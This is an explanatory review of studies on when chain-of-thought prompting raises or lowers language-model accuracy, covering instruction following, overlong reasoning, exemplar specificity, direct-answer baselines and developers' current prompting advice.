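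Another task asks how much water to put in one glass so that it would reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in a second glass of a different shape. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of tilting anything, and a chain of thought made no significant difference to their performance. The test had only 100 problems, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

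The last task is choosing the best of four apartments. People saw 48 statements about the apartments for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did something else. A model has every statement in its prompt and can add up the advantages. When the best apartment was clearly better, a chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20%, but mainly because it often reasoned without giving an answer.

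Liu and colleagues tested whether psychology was a better guide than chance by drawing random samples of 50 from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. None of the 100,000 samples had as large an average loss as Liu and colleagues' own 50 results. The calculation treats those 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks, so it probably makes psychology look like a more reliable guide than it is.

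### Instructions about form

A word limit or a ban on commas requires little calculation, but the model has to keep track of it while writing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested such instructions with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. On ComplexBench, where the requirements depend on one another, it lowered the scores of all 14.

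| Model | No steps (%) | CoT (%) | CoT, then the model checks its answer (%) | A classifier decides whether to use CoT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |

The IFEval losses in the table varied greatly. Llama 3 8B lost 16 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than half a point and also scored 90.2% with its built-in thinking mode.

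Li and colleagues read all the IFEval responses to find out what had changed. Steps helped with requirements that need deliberate construction, such as valid JSON or a text that uses the letter q six times. They hurt when the model focused on the content and broke a simple limit, or when it added a helpful explanation that broke a rule, such as an English comment in a response that had to be entirely in a foreign language.

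Li and colleagues also measured how much attention the model gave to the instruction's tokens while it wrote its answer, and found that attention was lower after a chain of thought. This is consistent with the failures but doesn't show that lower attention caused them, and the team offers it only as a partial explanation.

Of their remedies, they recommend training a classifier to predict when steps will help. The classifier usually did better than always using a chain of thought, but on IFEval it did worse than never using one for 10 of the 13 models with results for the remedies. The strongest models benefited more from checking their answers against the instructions, and three of them then scored higher than they had without any steps.

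### Irrelevant details and longer reasoning

The studies so far compare some written steps with none. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether reasoning for longer can make a reasoning model less accurate. They found no decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, and then designed tasks to provoke one.

In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also contains as many as five distractors, which are either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the math distractors and to about 80% with the code. Models often considered the simple answer in their reasoning, then went back to the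 distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but it had trouble with questions that resembled a famous paradox. Its accuracy on those questions rose with more distractors, at least when Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning. They think that o3 associated the familiar wording with a hard problem, and that more distractors made the wording harder to recognize.

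The team varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either requested more or less reasoning, or let the model decide how long to reason, collected five responses to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. When the model decided, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five math distractors dropped from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. There was no such drop when the team requested longer reasoning, so the long responses may have been long because the model was already confused.

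The same caution applies to logic puzzles, where o3-mini did better when asked for more reasoning but worse when its responses were longer without such a request. Yiu mentions a 2025 study by Wang and others in which wrong responses had 225% more tokens than right ones and far more changes in line of thought. This could have the same explanation. Claude Opus 4's decline is better evidence that length itself can do harm, since it also occurred when the researchers set the length.

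*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports similar evidence from questions about what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and limiting the number of thinking tokens improved results. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for reasons to support one. Making them reach a conclusion before comparing it with the options reduced this problem.

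### Exemplars that fit too narrowly

Whether a chain of thought helps also depends on how closely the worked examples in the prompt match the problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) studied this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* using Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the model must rearrange blocks into a given order. In their simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order stated.

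They wrote several prompts, from very general to very specific, and tested them on 261 of these simple problems. These are GPT-4's results:

| Prompt | Problems it is meant for | GPT-4 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exemplars, direct answer | Any | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 5.0 |
| Exemplars that justify each action and give the resulting state | Any planning problem in a standard format | 6.9 |
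| Exemplars that take all stacks apart, then build the goal | Any block problem | 51.3 |
| Exemplars that build one stack from blocks on the table | Only this kind of problem | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only very specific prompts bring a real improvement, and that the model matches patterns instead of learning a procedure. The first three rows support this. "Let's think step by step", which had helped so much on MultiArith, raised the score by about one point here, so the person writing the prompt has to do the work of making it effective. The fourth row is harder to reconcile with such a strong conclusion, because a prompt with a method for any block problem worked nearly as well for GPT-4 as the narrowest prompt.

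They also found that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt they used. The exemplars showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20. Accuracy also fell when they tested GPT-4 Turbo on larger versions of the last-letter puzzle and two other tasks from early chain-of-thought papers.

The decline alone doesn't show that the model failed to learn the procedure, since a small risk of error at each block would also make the model fail more often on taller stacks. The effect of making the prompt more general is better evidence for pattern matching, because the problems stayed the same.

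### Results from 2026

Most of these losses come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the newest models tested date from 2025. The 2026 studies test other tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would still lose accuracy on artificial grammars, faces, lists of vehicles or IFEval. The closest follow-up to the grammar task is *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias also measure statistical associations. Reasoning reduced the measured bias in some cases, which is an improvement here, but the experiments also found limits to the analogy.

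Written reasoning still lowers newer models' accuracy on some tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means when the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on questions with trick wording and questions about everyday physics. The model's first answer to these is sometimes right, and further reasoning can lead the model to abandon it.

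Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested simple operations on letters. The clearest loss they found was in recognizing palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on 800 words and random strings, with its thinking mode on and off.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| One | 0.899 | 0.819 |
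| Four | 0.952 | 0.886 |

Thinking helped when there were no exemplars but hurt when there were some. With four exemplars, the whole loss came from real palindromes, of which the model recognized 91% without thinking and 77% with it. Larni and colleagues suggest that the reasoning interferes with a task the model can already do, but this doesn't explain why thinking helped without exemplars. The exemplars, which contained only questions and answers, may have conflicted with the instruction to think. Gemma4-31B, the other model tested with and without thinking, did about equally well both ways on most of the tasks, so the result may be peculiar to one model.

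In driving, the effect of written steps varied with the model's ability. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to choose a direction from camera images. Each version started with more training on driving than the last, and they taught each to answer either directly or after a chain of thought.

| Starting model | Direct answer (F1, %) | CoT first (F1, %) | Change (points) |
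| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No driving training | 63.73 | 68.89 | +5.16 |
| General driving | 70.40 | 69.13 | −1.27 |
| Driving and recognizing objects | 73.49 | 72.14 | −1.35 |

Lin and colleagues think the reversal happens because a weak model needs the description as a guide, while a stronger one can get the direction from the image, so the description adds a chance for error. When the team reversed the directions in the model's reasoning, the score of the third version fell from 72.14% to 16.80%, which shows that the model relied on the text.

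The losses were small and depended on how good the written steps were. When the team trained the third version on shorter, better-organized reasoning, it scored 73.85%, slightly above the score for answering directly. On a robot-arm benchmark, a chain of thought raised a different model's success rate from 62.0% to 67.1%.

Training the model to give its decision first and explain it afterwards produced the best results on both tasks, 74.50% on driving and 69.2% with the robot arm. Since the explanation comes after the decision, the gain over direct answers must come from training. Wei and colleagues had found no such gain, but they only put reasoning after the answer in a few exemplars and never trained their models on it.

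## What prompting adds to models that already reason in writing

The experiments of 2022 gave the same model two prompts, one that led to written steps and one that led to a direct answer, and compared the accuracy of the answers. That comparison has become hard to run because many current models write out some working whether or not the prompt calls for it, and several leading ones no longer have a setting that turns this off.

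OpenAI, for example, rejects requests that set the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol to "none". GPT-5.5, the newest model that Ward and colleagues tested without written reasoning, still accepts that setting. Some of the cheaper current models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, also accept it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers can't turn off thinking in either model. They also can't write the beginning of the reply themselves, which is another way to get an answer without written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 as models that still let developers turn thinking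 off.

### "Think step by step" in 2025

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured how much telling models to think step by step helps them answer the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. They tested five non-reasoning models and three reasoning models, and asked each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", another told it to think step by step, and the third gave neither instruction and did not require an answer format.

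In the ordinary models, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Answers also became more variable. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions each model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points, or 20 questions, and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points, or 34 questions.

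Average accuracy can rise while this stricter score falls. Suppose written steps raise accuracy on a hard question from 20% to 60% but introduce a 2% chance of error on an easy question that the model always got right before. The probability of answering the easy question correctly 25 times in a row then falls from 1 to 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60. Someone who asks each question once still gets more correct answers on average with the steps.

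The reasoning models gained very little from prompting. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini got right every time also fell by 26. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of about 10 to 20 seconds.

With the third prompt, most replies from the ordinary models began with a short chain of thought anyway. Meincke and colleagues found that asking for steps had little effect on models that did this. Part of the gain over direct answers therefore arose because the direct prompt told the models to leave out working they would normally have done.

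### Two kinds of direct answer

A model may also ignore such an instruction and write out its working all the same. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often this happens and how much it distorts the results. They compared a chain of thought with two baselines:

- For the requested baseline, the prompt tells the model to give only the final answer, without any working. Nothing stops the model from writing more.
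- For the forced baseline, the researchers write the beginning of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for working.

Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the model to answer directly. In the other 16, researchers asked for a direct answer, showed the model examples with answers but no reasoning, or just gave it the question.

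In one example, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had to divide 10 by ⅔. It wrote 218 tokens when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. When the prompt asked for only the final answer, it still wrote 84 tokens, starting with an explanation that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. The forced answer took 12 tokens.

In their main experiment, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They repeated everything with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the result would not depend on the wording of a single prompt.

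They call a requested answer long if it has more than 16 tokens. On average, 43% of a model's answers were long on each of the two math benchmarks, and 32% were long on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long.

Not every long answer contains reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had a language model classify 2,525 answers, and two people checked a sample of its judgments. Between 44% and 68% of the long answers, depending on the benchmark, included at least one step that the question had not already stated. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of the short answers contained a step.

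The long answers were much more accurate than forced answers. On the same MATH-500 questions, long answers were right 38.0% of the time, forced answers 17.7%, and chains of thought 46.9%. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, so the baseline tended to include written working where it could help most.

### A gain of 2.7 points or 16 points

Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, was the most accurate model on both math benchmarks. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, a chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. Both comparisons used the same questions and chain-of-thought prompt.

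A simple calculation accounts for most of the difference. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers and R its accuracy with requested answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

R = wC + (1 − w)F, and so C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

The gain over requested answers should therefore be the gain over forced answers times 1 − w. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions (w = 0.79), so the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller set of 100 questions from each benchmark, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

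| Qwen4-Max, reasoning mode off | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer (%) | 90.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| Requested answer (%) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 84.0 | 63.5 |
| Chain of thought (%) | 96.3 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| Long requested answers, w (%) | 76 | 76 | 39 | 1 |
| Gain over forced answers (points) | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain over requested answers (points) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
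| Estimate from 1 − w (points) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

For HotpotQA, whose answers are often long names, w counts answers of more than 64 tokens.

### Which models seem to gain most

Models differ greatly in w, the share of questions on which they write out their working when asked for a direct answer, so measuring gains against requested answers instead of forced ones can change which model appears to benefit more. If w were the same for every model, all the gains would shrink in the same proportion and keep their order. Suppose a chain of thought raises model A from 40% with forced answers to 80%, and model B from 50% to 75%, gains of 40 and 25 points. If A writes out its working on three quarters of the questions when asked for a direct answer, and B on none, their gains over requested answers are about 10 and 25 points, and B appears to benefit more.

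Changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of these reversals involved sizeable differences. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines changed order. Changing only the prompt template reversed far fewer pairs.

Some published conclusions depend on the choice of baseline. One is that larger models benefit more from a chain of thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight series of models under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. The main result of Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis, that a chain of thought helps symbolic tasks more than language tasks, held under both baselines.

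On GSM8K, adding five exemplars with bare answers lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points on average but raised that of forced answers by 2.9. The exemplars mostly suppressed the models' working, apparently by leading them to answer briefly, since the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. A researcher using only the requested baseline might instead conclude that the exemplars confused the models.

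This also suggests that the earliest results are fairly reliable. Wei and colleagues used exemplars containing only answers for their direct-answer baseline, so their models probably wrote few intermediate steps. Later comparisons that asked for a direct answer without exemplars are more likely to understate the gain.

The choice of baseline also affects which models a team would pick for chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chain of thought with only a third of its models and asks the rest for direct answers. If the team chose models by their gains over forced answers on MATH-500, it would lose 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best choice. Multiplying each gain by 1 − w first would reduce the loss to 0.8 points. The team could estimate w from the lengths of about 50 answers, without knowing which were correct.

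### Where the correction fails

The correction reduced the number of reversed pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

Ariel and colleagues held back HotpotQA until they had finished their other analyses, then used it to test their findings. Changing the baseline again reversed 21% of the pairs, but the correction did not help. The names that serve as answers can be longer than 16 tokens without any reasoning, and raising the threshold to 64 tokens missed most of the answers that did contain reasoning. The median gain from a chain of thought was also only 0.7 points on this benchmark, so small differences were enough to change the order.

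The forced baseline also isn't a clean measure of what a model can do without steps, because starting the model's reply for it can itself change the answer. When asked for a direct answer on MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote almost no working and scored 36.2%, but it scored 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. Written reasoning can't explain the 14.5-point gain, since the forced answers left no room for it.

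The models in the main experiment were small by 2026 standards, and all the benchmarks were in English. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, gave similar results. The two baselines gave different results in 9 of the 45 pairwise comparisons of these larger models on the three main benchmarks.

### The instruction and the steps

The small gains that Meincke and colleagues reported measure the effect of an instruction to write steps, not the effect of the steps themselves. A reasoning model normally reasons before it answers either prompt, so both conditions include written steps. The instruction added only 2.9 points for o3-mini, but the reasoning itself could still provide a large benefit, like the one GPT-5.6 Sol showed when it traced programs.

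The instruction "Let's think step by step" still helps models that don't reason unless asked. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, scored 56.5% on GSM8K when asked for the answer alone, and almost never gave long answers. With the instruction, it scored 96.8%. This 40-point gain is larger than the 30-point gain Kojima and colleagues found for a 2022 model on the same benchmark.

Ariel and colleagues also tested eight models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on. Seven were Qwen models.

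| Condition | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| Requested answer | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think step by step", reasoning mode off | 95.5 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning mode on, up to 30,720 tokens | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| Reasoning mode on, cut at 3,072 tokens | 79.9 | 51.7 |

The old prompt did better on average than the built-in mode, although it had a limit of only 3,072 tokens. This was mainly because some models in the built-in mode reasoned until they ran out of tokens, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Models that usually finished came close to the prompted result on GSM8K and exceeded it on MATH-500. On problems of this difficulty, the 2022 prompt can substitute for a reasoning mode while using fewer tokens. It is less clear whether this holds for harder problems that need more than 3,072 tokens.

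Written steps now have less room to improve scores on easy benchmarks. Qwen4-Max answered 90.2% of the GSM8K questions correctly with forced answers, so reasoning of any kind could add at most 9.8 points. The strongest GPT-3 model in Kojima and colleagues' tests scored 10.4% without steps or exemplars. As models solve more problems in a single pass, steps stop helping on easy benchmarks first, and a study that uses only those benchmarks will find small gains under either baseline.

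### What developers advise

Developers now discourage the prompts that made chains of thought popular. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for o3 and similar models, says "think step by step" is unnecessary for reasoning models and can sometimes hinder them. The guide gives no measurements for this, but the losses that Meincke and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with the warning. The prompting advice in OpenAI's newer GPT-6 guide covers initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, and does not mention the phrase.

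Settings have replaced prompt wording as the way to control how much a model reasons. Anthropic's migration guide recommends deleting prompt lines that ask for less thinking and lowering the effort level instead. Google recommends Gemini's high thinking level for multi-step planning and other work that needs deep reasoning. OpenAI describes reasoning effort as a setting for fine-tuning results and advises against relying on it as the main way to fix poor ones.

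Advice on exemplars is more cautious than negative. OpenAI's guide for the o-series recommends trying a prompt without exemplars first, then adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It advises matching them closely to the instructions, since a mismatch can produce poor results. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still covers examples as a technique for current models. In a table of published claims, Ariel and colleagues list two findings against exemplars. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 worse, and Cheng and others found that exemplars with chains of thought added nothing to "Let's think step by step" in strong models such as Qwen2.5. In 2022, such exemplars had still added 8 points on GSM8K.

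Developers also advise against writing out the steps for the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. For GPT-5.6, it adds that users often don't need to prescribe every step but should still supply hard constraints and success criteria. In 2025, Anthropic gave an example of a math prompt to avoid, with instructions to identify the variables, set up the equation and solve for x. It recommended first asking the model to think thoroughly and try several approaches, and adding more specific steps only if that failed.

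This is close to the opposite of what the 2022 papers recommended, but the exception for tasks that require specific steps is important. A company may need its software to check a customer's identity before discussing an account, however capable the model is, because the check is part of the task rather than an aid to reasoning.

### Prompts that divide the problem

A reasoning model may still benefit from splitting a problem into subproblems, as in least-to-most prompting, even if the advice against prescribing its steps is right. The model can choose its own subproblems, and the benefit may come from solving them separately.

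Some tests of structured prompts suggest that newer models gain less from them. According to Ariel and colleagues' table, Khan found in 2025 that a more constrained form of chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4o but did worse than the ordinary form with GPT-5. In 2026, Rudyk and others found that structured prompts for writing Python functions helped newer GPT models less or made them perform worse, while Qwen models kept benefiting from exemplars. Preet and others found small gains from prompting techniques, whereas turning on a model's reasoning added 2.1 to 12.7 points.

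Experiments that divided the work among several requests or calls had mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when it had to give only a few moves at a time. But a handwritten decomposition helped Qwen3-8B with dependent function calls, and splitting a long list into pieces helped GPT-5. In both successful cases, dividing the task gave the model either the result of an outside function or a short enough piece of text to work on, which a longer chain of thought could not provide.

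Developers still use this kind of division through subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each take on part of a task. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide notes that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less often than a developer wants, and offers a prompt that tells it to delegate whenever this could save time or improve quality. OpenAI recommends subagents for tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts. Least-to-most prompting was instead designed for problems in which each part depends on the answer to the one before.

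None of these experiments compares least-to-most prompting in its original form with a reasoning model's own chain of thought. A fair test would also have to give both methods the same number of tokens, since prompting a model to list subproblems may help simply by making it reason for longer.
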